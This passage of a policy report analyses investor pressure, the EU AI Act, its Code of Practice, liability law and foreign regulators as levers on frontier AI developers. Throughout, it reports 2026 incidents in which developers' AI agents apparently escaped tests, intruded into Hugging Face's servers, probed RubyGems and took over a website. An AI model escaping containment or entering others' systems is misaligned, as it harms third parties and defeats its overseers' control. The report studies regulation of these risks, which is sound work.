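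### What diversified owners stand to lose

An index fund owns a little of almost every listed company, so it cannot escape a catastrophe by selling one of them. This should make it more cautious than an investor who owns only AI shares. In the earlier example, a developer could spend $1 billion a year to spare the public $5 billion of expected harm but would save only $250 million itself. Suppose a fund owns 5 per cent of the developer and of every other listed company, and $2 billion of the avoided harm would have fallen on those other companies. The fund's share of the cost is $50 million and its share of the savings is about $112 million, so it should want the developer to spend the money.

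Fund managers have little reason to press AI developers about risk. They charge low fees, and rival funds would get the same benefit without doing any of the work. Diversified investors also own the companies that sell chips and computing power to AI developers. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend about $121 billion with Google's cloud business alone. A slowdown in AI development that made a catastrophe less likely could therefore also reduce the profits of some of the largest companies these investors own.

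Directors do not have to consider what else their shareholders own. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit arguing that Meta's directors should have protected diversified shareholders from the harm Meta did to the rest of the economy. He held that directors owe their duty to shareholders as investors in that particular company. A public benefit corporation's directors may take the wider harm into account, but shareholders would still struggle to make them do so.

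Large funds that act together also risk being sued. Texas and other states brought a competition case against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, alleging that they had used their shares in coal companies to reduce output. A joint demand that AI developers all delay their next models would look much more like the coal case than a joint demand that they isolate their test machines, which would be fairly safe from such a claim.

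## What EU law requires of US developers

Shareholders can ask for better containment, but the founders of Anthropic and Meta can outvote them. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and part of it applies specifically to the most capable models.

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2). Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. A company with all its staff and servers in San Francisco therefore comes under the Act when it starts selling subscriptions in Lyon.

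Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a developer from outside the EU to first appoint a representative there. The representative checks that the developer has prepared its documents and met its duties, and keeps the documents for 10 years. It also answers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This could give the office an early warning, though the developer chooses the representative and presumably pays it.

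### Which models carry the safety duties

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can either produce language or turn text into images or video.

The strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would pass that threshold in under 12 days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable.

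The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Since the Commission expects developers to estimate before a large training run starts whether they will pass the threshold, it may hear about a model months before customers do. A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones, but it generally can't rely on good safeguards.

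These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by August 2025. The Commission treats all versions a developer builds from one large training run as the same model. A product released this year under a new name could therefore qualify for the later deadline if it was built from an old run.

### What the Act itself requires

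The European Commission's *Article 53* text requires all developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must describe how the developer tested the model and the results, which could help an investigator after an accident. The other three requirements have little to do with catastrophic risk.

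The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- Evaluation: the developer tests the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, where testers try to make it do something dangerous. It must document the results.
- Risk assessment and mitigation: the developer assesses and reduces systemic risks to the EU from developing, selling or using the model.
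- Incident reports: the developer tracks serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible remedies.
- Cybersecurity: the developer adequately protects the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on.

The European Commission counts a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model as a reportable incident, including one in which the model copies its own weights out of the company. Deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure are also reportable.

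These duties directly cover testing, protection of weights and incident reporting, but the wording is very general. For example, Article 55 doesn't specify whether "adequate" protection means cutting a test machine off from the internet.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

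| What a signatory promises | What it involves | Nearest catastrophic-risk practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety framework with risk tiers | Defining levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards for each | Dangerous-capability tests |
| Forecasts | Estimating when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far | Dangerous-capability tests |
| A decision on whether risk is acceptable | Going ahead with development, release or use only if it is | Delaying a release |
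| Safety mitigations | Measures such as filtering and monitoring what goes into and comes out of a model | Monitoring |
| Security mitigations | Guarding weights against outsiders, dishonest staff and the model itself | Protection of model weights, some containment |
| A model report | Sending the AI Office its risk assessment and its reasons for going ahead | Outside review |
| Independent evaluation | Having qualified outsiders test the model, with exceptions | Outside review |
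| Deadlines for serious incidents | Reporting within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Incident reports |

To make the forecasts, a developer must think about next year's safeguards before it needs them. The AI Office could also learn from the model reports about work that customers never see. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that a report must describe how the developer has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report must also outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

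The chapter has two weaknesses. First, each developer defines its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable, so a company in a hurry can set a lenient limit and stay within it. Second, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Few people outside the companies can test a frontier model well, so the exemption for failed searches may often apply.

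The deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter than California's 15 days. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Both periods start when it learns that its model was involved. A five-day deadline would have changed little after the Hugging Face break-in, because it would have expired on 23 July at the earliest, two days after OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility.

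The security measures include keeping models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, to stop them from copying themselves to outside systems. That is close to what OpenAI needed in July, but its models did their damage by reaching other companies' servers, which an agent can do without its weights leaving the developer's systems.

### Who signed

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised the rest, especially the copyright part, as harmful to innovation. xAI's partial signature hardly matters for catastrophic risk, which the Safety and Security chapter covers.

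Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta was still the most prominent holdout in May 2026, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Article 55 still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the Code. Meta has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and it can expect more requests for information than signatories get. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. The advantages of signing are modest, but signing adds little burden for a developer that already does most of what the Code requires.

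### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Four articles of the Act set out the Commission's powers.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. For example, the Commission could ask for the results of every hacking test on a particular model.

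The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, under the European Commission's *Article 92*, if the documents are not enough or if there may be a systemic risk to investigate. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This outside review is much more thorough than an auditor's reading of a company's policies.

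Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. To avoid this, the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

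The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

| Worldwide turnover in the previous year | 3 per cent | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
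| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |
| €60 billion | €1.8 billion | €1.8 billion |

Christoph puts the maximum fine for Google's parent, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for a developer that refuses to supply information or access. But the official text of Article 101 applies the 3 per cent maximum to those refusals too. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* places the lower figure in a separate article, on misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies. If a developer faced a smaller fine for hiding its test results than for failing the tests, it would have a reason to hide the results.

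If Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion in every quarter of a year, the maximum fine the following year would be about $2 billion. Even a 10 per cent chance of paying that would justify spending up to $200 million on compliance, which would buy many isolated test machines, but it would not justify a 90-day delay that cost $5.4 billion in revenue. The EU's power to withdraw a model could justify such a delay, because if a fifth of the company's revenue came from the EU, losing that market would cost it $13.6 billion a year.

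Basing the fine on the previous year's turnover also helps fast-growing companies. If turnover rises fivefold in a year, the maximum fine is only 0.6 per cent of current turnover.

The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. The developer has at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine. Fines are therefore a slow way to influence a launch planned for next month.

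Evaluations need people who understand frontier models. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic risk as small and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July law that amended the Act, calls for adequate staff but also gives the office more products to supervise.

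That law is some evidence that the frontier rules will last. It postponed the main rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. European lawmakers were evidently willing to give industry more time, but they did not change the August 2026 date for enforcing the frontier rules.

### The exemption for research before release

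The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, or to models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. These exemptions spare a university laboratory from preparing regulatory documents for every experiment. They also make it unclear whether the Act covers some of the most dangerous work at a frontier developer, including tests like the one that ended at Hugging Face.

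The exemption is narrower than it appears. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and signatories to the Code promise to assess and manage risk throughout the model's life. A developer that intends to sell a model in the EU therefore can't ignore what happened during training. The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", though an accidental escape from a laboratory test may not count as such testing.

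EU law is less clear about a model that the company never sells. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market at least when that use is essential to a product or service offered in the EU, or when it affects the rights of people there. A model that checks every answer ChatGPT gives to European customers would probably qualify, but one that only helps engineers in San Francisco design the next model might not.

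Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that how the Act treats internal use is an open question. He argues that it covers a model once staff start using it, unless the model's sole purpose is scientific research, but that testing before then is exempt. On this view, the Act covers a prototype that already writes a company's software, but may not cover one that the company is still testing for hacking ability.

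The July break-in involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype that OpenAI described as internal-only. If Sol was already on the EU market, the Act's exemption for testing before release would not apply to it. The Act might also cover the prototype if it came from the same training run as a model on sale, because the Commission would treat the two as one model. If it came from a new run, OpenAI could fairly argue that the Act did not apply. California's SB 53 avoids this doubt because it expressly covers internal use.

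This gap could grow if a developer used its most capable model only in-house, to speed up research, and sold Europeans a weaker one. The duties would then apply most clearly to the less dangerous model.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU is also making it easier to sue AI developers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. American courts have not settled whether software is a product.

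Liability is strict, but an injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Breaking a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm leads to a similar presumption, so a breach of the AI Act might help a claimant win.

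A developer can escape liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. Because the test is what anyone could have known, choosing not to look for a danger does not help a company qualify for the defence. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages testing.

The directive would suit European cases similar to the chatbot lawsuits. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim, so it would not help a company whose servers a model had entered. It also does not cover a model that the developer never put on the market. It therefore has the same gaps as American product liability for catastrophic-risk practices.

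A directive works through national law, so each of the 27 member states has to adopt its own version by 9 December 2026. A person generally can't rely on the directive alone to sue a private company, so if a state is late, its residents may have to use older rules for a time.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal, would have helped more with negligence claims by giving victims access to evidence and letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on each country's ordinary law of negligence.

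### Whether developers apply EU rules worldwide

Most people whom an AI catastrophe could harm live outside the EU, and European rules protect them better if developers follow those rules everywhere. In 2012, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called the global spread of EU rules through companies the "Brussels effect". She argued that it occurs when the EU has a large market, a capable regulator and strict rules, when companies can't avoid those rules by moving, and when making separate versions of a product costs more than making one.

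Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They expected at least some of the EU's rules to spread, particularly through large American technology companies whose products the AI Act would classify as high-risk. They wrote before ChatGPT's release and before lawmakers added rules on general-purpose models, so their forecast needs checking against what companies have done since.

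| Product | What happened in the EU | Main legal issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after its launch in 180 other countries and territories | Privacy |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | Meta's September 2024 licence excluded developers based in the EU | Meta had complained of unpredictable regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Competition rules |
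| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, more than two months after the United States | OpenAI gave little explanation |

Companies can evidently treat Europe separately when a rule governs who gets a product and when. Most of these disputes were over privacy or competition, not the AI Act, but the same tactic would work against the Act. A developer that releases a model in America in March and in Europe in June can put off the report due at its European release. The three-month delay would hardly protect Europeans if the model can help someone make a pathogen.

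Other practices are much harder to divide by country. A developer trains one model, and a thief could use its weights anywhere, so the developer gains almost nothing by protecting the copy on a Dublin server and neglecting the one in Texas. Once it has paid outside evaluators to test the model for the EU, it also has their results when it decides on an American release. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for testing and security, and weakest for delaying a release.

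There is limited evidence of this. After Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI let users worldwide stop it from training on their conversations. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework and published one that August, within weeks of signing the Safety and Security chapter. It had already promised a framework at an international summit in Seoul, so the Code probably only sped up publication.

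Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had safety frameworks before the Code existed, and the Code draws heavily on them. For these companies, the EU rules have so far mostly allowed a regulator to check promises they had already made. That could matter a good deal when one of them wants to weaken its policy to keep up with competitors. Anthropic can revise its Responsible Scaling Policy on its own authority, but as a signatory it has to give the AI Office the updated framework and be ready to defend the change.

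## How the EU has enforced its AI rules since August 2026

Before August 2026, the AI Office could question developers but could not make them answer. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the office could compel answers from 2 August. Four months later, the office had questioned dozens of companies but did not appear to have opened a formal case against any of them.

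In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission had called technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and said it might use its new powers where discussion was not enough.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic tell the Commission about their models' intrusions before announcing them |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers take effect |
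| 24 August | It sends its first formal requests for information |
| 1 September | The Commission confirms that it has written to more than 30 companies |
| By 12 October | It puts questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the escaped agents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal cases may open in December or January |

### What the AI Office asked

Press reports date the first requests differently because the Commission sent them a week before it confirmed them. Mätzler, whose law firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed the requests that same week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies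 using new AI powers* reports that the Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September.

The figure of 30 companies overstates the safety effort. Virkkunen told Euractiv that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Other developers of such models received no safety questions because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. She did not name the companies.

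The safety questions were well chosen, in part because they covered containment, which failed in July. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model's weights, how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with their recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. On 9 October she told the AI Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

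A developer can ignore the first letter without being fined, but the Commission can then send a second request, which the developer can be fined for ignoring.

The questions about the escaped agents came later. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen spoke in Dublin that day about the AI Office's requests, but she named no company and listed the same three topics as in August, so her speech is weak evidence of a new round of requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) is better evidence, because it reported on 12 October that the Commission wanted answers from both companies. According to Constantin, who cites Euronews, the AI Office wrote to them because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

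According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a Commission spokesperson later said the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission had also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Whether a formal case has opened

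No proceedings had opened by early December. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission must open proceedings before it can impose a fine, but it can demand information, evaluate a model or request safeguards without them. It could already order OpenAI to hand over a model for testing. A formal case would mainly add publicity and the prospect of a fine, which OpenAI would presumably like to avoid shortly before it sells shares to the public.

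### Whether the Act covers an escape from a test

OpenAI and Anthropic have a good defence. Both companies' models escaped during tests, and lawyers cited by Constantin think the Act's exemption for research before release puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. In their view, the duty to manage a model's risks starts when the company puts the model on sale, so a company cannot breach it during earlier tests.

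According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources had a different theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would then be the company's poor judgement of what its model might do, and the escape would be evidence of it. Article 55 gives this theory some support because it also covers risks from a model's development, a word that would add little if nothing before release counted. The lawyers could answer that the word makes a developer account for how it built a model that it now sells, and does not apply to a prototype that it never sells.

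Both arguments are reasonable, and which one wins probably depends on the model. The Commission's best case concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, if it was already on sale in the EU when the test began. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) described Sol as OpenAI's flagship a week after the company accepted responsibility for the break-in. The Commission would have a much weaker case over the internal prototype. For Anthropic, the answer depends on which Claude models it was testing and when it released them.

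A settlement could avoid the question. Christoph compares the Act's procedure for binding commitments to EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their behaviour and the regulator closes the case without finding a breach. OpenAI could promise to run every hacking test on isolated machines and let the AI Office inspect them. This would do more for containment than a fine would. But a settlement would leave the next developer free to argue that the exemption covers its tests. If the Commission fought the case and lost in court, every developer could rely on the exemption until lawmakers changed it, so both sides have a reason to settle.

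### The dispute over RubyGems

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company did not file a formal report about RubyGems, an online registry where programmers share software (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

Independent security researchers revealed the incident on 11 September. They said OpenAI's agents had targeted the RubyGems registry in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it had not been able to confirm the claim about the flaw.

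The Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. If OpenAI's account is right, there was nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right, OpenAI could argue that an attempted break-in is not a breach. The counterargument is that being unable to confirm an attack does not rule one out, and that a company that does not know what its agents did is badly placed to decide that the incident wasn't serious.

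OpenAI also filed no report when its agents took over a German-language website and used it as a discussion forum. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading the reporting duty narrowly. The Commission has not accused OpenAI of breaking the law over either incident, though it had warned the industry in early September to take reporting seriously.

A reporting threshold based on damage suits a regulator that wants to punish harm much better than one that wants early warnings, since an agent that fails to break into a software registry has still shown that it will attempt break-ins. The AI Office could fix much of this by publishing guidance that counts any unauthorised attempt to enter another organisation's systems as reportable. Developers would object to the paperwork, and the office would need staff to read the reports.

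### Staff

The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, a Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Stan's headline figure of 36 covers only the unit for frontier models. In June, Virkkunen said the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

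Dividing the AI Office's 38 safety staff equally among eight large developers would leave fewer than five people to read each developer's risk reports, question its engineers and follow up its accidents. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them joined the two teams that Soares describes, the total would be 110, 50 fewer than recommended for 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, which seems right.

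The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it has set up a secure channel for whistleblowers. The channel could be more useful than several extra inspectors, because an engineer at a developer may know about a badly isolated test months before regulators think to ask about it.

The Commission will find it harder to hire outside evaluators. When it appoints an expert to test a model, it has to take into account any contract the expert has had with that or another developer in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but the people who know most about testing frontier models often work for the companies that build them.

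Without its own testers, the office has to trust what developers write. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

### Access to models before and after August

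In May 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. OpenAI offered it access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, presented the offer as a way to help defend Europe's institutions and infrastructure. Anthropic had discussed Claude Mythos, its own model with unusual hacking abilities, with the AI Office several times but had not granted access. It also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

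A Commission spokesperson said that once the new powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. Anthropic had offered ENISA access by June, two months before anyone could compel it to do so. The approaching deadline may have contributed to the offer, as may weeks of public criticism.

A company that volunteers access can choose the model, the agency and the purpose. OpenAI offered access to help defend European networks, and the Commission had not yet decided which of its bodies would use the model (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). An agency that uses a model to find security flaws in a power company's software will learn how good the model is at hacking, but not whether the developer tests it on isolated machines.

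Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order developers to give it access to their AI models, including the weights, on terms it sets. It does not seem to have used this power with OpenAI or Anthropic, because in December it described its dealings with them over the incidents as requests for information only. The power may still have led the companies to give better answers, since a developer that replies vaguely now risks an inspection.

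### What developers changed because of the Act

The AI Act's clearest effect is on reporting. Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the intrusions before the public knew (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI had much less reason to file a report in Brussels before the Act required one. The information still reached the Commission too late to help Hugging Face.

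In mid-September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models faster, and disclosed further cases. The Act probably contributed, since the Commission had published its warning about incident reports earlier that month. But OpenAI might well have written the framework without any European law, because the RubyGems researchers had embarrassed the company only days before, current and former employees of AI companies were voicing concerns in public, and the heads of several leading developers had just agreed to do more on safety.

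Other safety work started too early to be a response to the AI Office's questions. OpenAI was already slowing its research in August to improve security, and the main developers' safety frameworks are older than the Code of Practice. The Commission says its discussions since August 2025 have aimed to improve how developers assess and reduce risk, but it gives no example of a practice that changed as a result.

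There is also some evidence that developers ignored the Act. Euractiv reported that a year after developers were first required to publish a summary of their training data, many had published only a sketchy one or none. Writing a summary is easy compared with isolating a test network, so these companies evidently did not fear the AI Office very much before it could fine them. Mätzler describes the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative and thinks the August requests show that it now expects companies to be ready.

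The best evidence of the Commission's influence would be the replies to its question about what OpenAI and Anthropic have changed since the summer. But those replies are confidential, and developers have a strong incentive to credit the regulator with improvements they had already planned.

### Whether the pressure will last

The law itself looks fairly secure. The July amendments delayed other parts of the Act but did not change the AI Office's powers over frontier models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the amendments also ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

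Enforcement is less secure because the Commission can quietly decide not to open a case, and US pressure gives it a reason to hesitate. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". In December 2025, his administration had threatened to restrict European companies, including SAP and Mistral, and had barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the United States.

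Trump's July threat did not stop the AI Office from sending its requests a month later. But such requests do an American company little harm, and a large fine or an order to withdraw a model would be a much harder test of the Commission's willingness to defy him. The Commission may meet less US opposition over the escaped agents than over most issues. Trump's own AI task force told companies in October to report and fix rogue behaviour, so it would be awkward for the White House to defend OpenAI against similar questions from Brussels.

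The Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November has encouraged the EU to renew its push for a global AI agreement, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. The victory doesn't remove the trade threat, which comes from the president.

The Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to address illegal content and other risks, is the best guide to how quickly the Commission acts. Its duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X that December. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed, but none led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the early cases still persuaded platforms to take the law more seriously.

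The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. If it opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and took as long, a fine would come around the end of 2028, nearly two and a half years after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could make a binding promise to isolate test machines much sooner if it preferred that to waiting.

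## What regulators outside the US and EU can make US developers do

A country can write a rule for a foreign company much more easily than it can make the company obey. International law generally lets a state regulate conduct abroad that has serious effects at home, so South Korea or Australia can impose duties on a company in San Francisco. But a state may not send officials to enforce those duties on another state's territory without permission. An international court set out that principle in the *Lotus* case in 1927. American courts generally don't collect foreign governments' fines either.

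In October 2025 Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. 4chan refused to pay, and had already sued Ofcom in a US court.

A foreign regulator therefore needs control over something that the developer doesn't want to lose. It has seven main levers:

- Market access: the government makes compliance a condition of doing business in the country.
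- A local representative: the developer must name someone in the country who accepts legal papers and answers to the regulator.
- Staff and assets: a court can summon a local manager or seize money from a local bank account.
- Blocking orders: internet providers cut off the service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's Grok in January 2026 after people used it to make sexual images of real women, and restored it within a month.
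- Government contracts: ministries stop using the product. Australia banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025.
- Criminal law: prosecutors charge the company, or an executive who visits the country.
- Data-protection law: a regulator fines a developer for mishandling personal data, or orders it to stop training on that data.

Brazil used several of these against the social network X in 2024. X had closed its Brazilian office and refused to name a legal representative, so a Supreme Court judge had the site blocked and froze the local accounts of Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies. X named a representative, paid about $5 million in fines and was back online in just over five weeks.

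### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Large foreign AI companies without a Korean office must name a representative there. A company can count as large by averaging at least a million Korean users a day. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for handling safety incidents.

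These duties cover much of what failed at OpenAI in July, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Anthropic took in that much every ten seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. How much the Act improves safety therefore depends on whether developers want to stay on good terms with the Korean government. Many do, because Korea is a large market for paid chatbots and makes most of the world's advanced AI memory chips.

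Korea's privacy regulator has already fined OpenAI under an older law. The 2023 fine, for taking too long to report a leak of 687 Korean users' data, was 3.6 million won, or less than $3,000.

Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines. Companies are supposed to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harm and give advice. In October 2025, officials asked OpenAI to stop its Sora 2 video generator from copying anime characters, and in January 2026 they asked X to fix Grok. A developer can decline to answer if a Japanese official asks, for example, how it isolates its test machines.

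### The United Kingdom

British officials have unusually good access to American frontier models but no law that guarantees it. The government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release. In 2025 it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways to bypass the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses. Until June 2026, Britain and the United States were the only governments with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026). The institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

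The institute's testing is the kind of outside review that reduces catastrophic risk. Developers accept it because they get free expert testing and can tell customers and ministers that they had it. But developers decide which models to share and when, and the institute cannot stop a release or inspect the networks where a company runs its own tests.

Ofcom has much stronger powers over a narrower subject. Under the Online Safety Act, it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and ask a court to block a service. Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok's sexual images on 12 January 2026. Two days later, X said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. However, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of such images by the separate Grok app, because the Act did not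 cover every kind of chatbot. The Act also does not cover an agent that escapes from a test.

Before it won the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but its government has not introduced a bill. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham hopes to secure it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and has indicated that international principles should come before a British law.

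### Canada, Brazil and India

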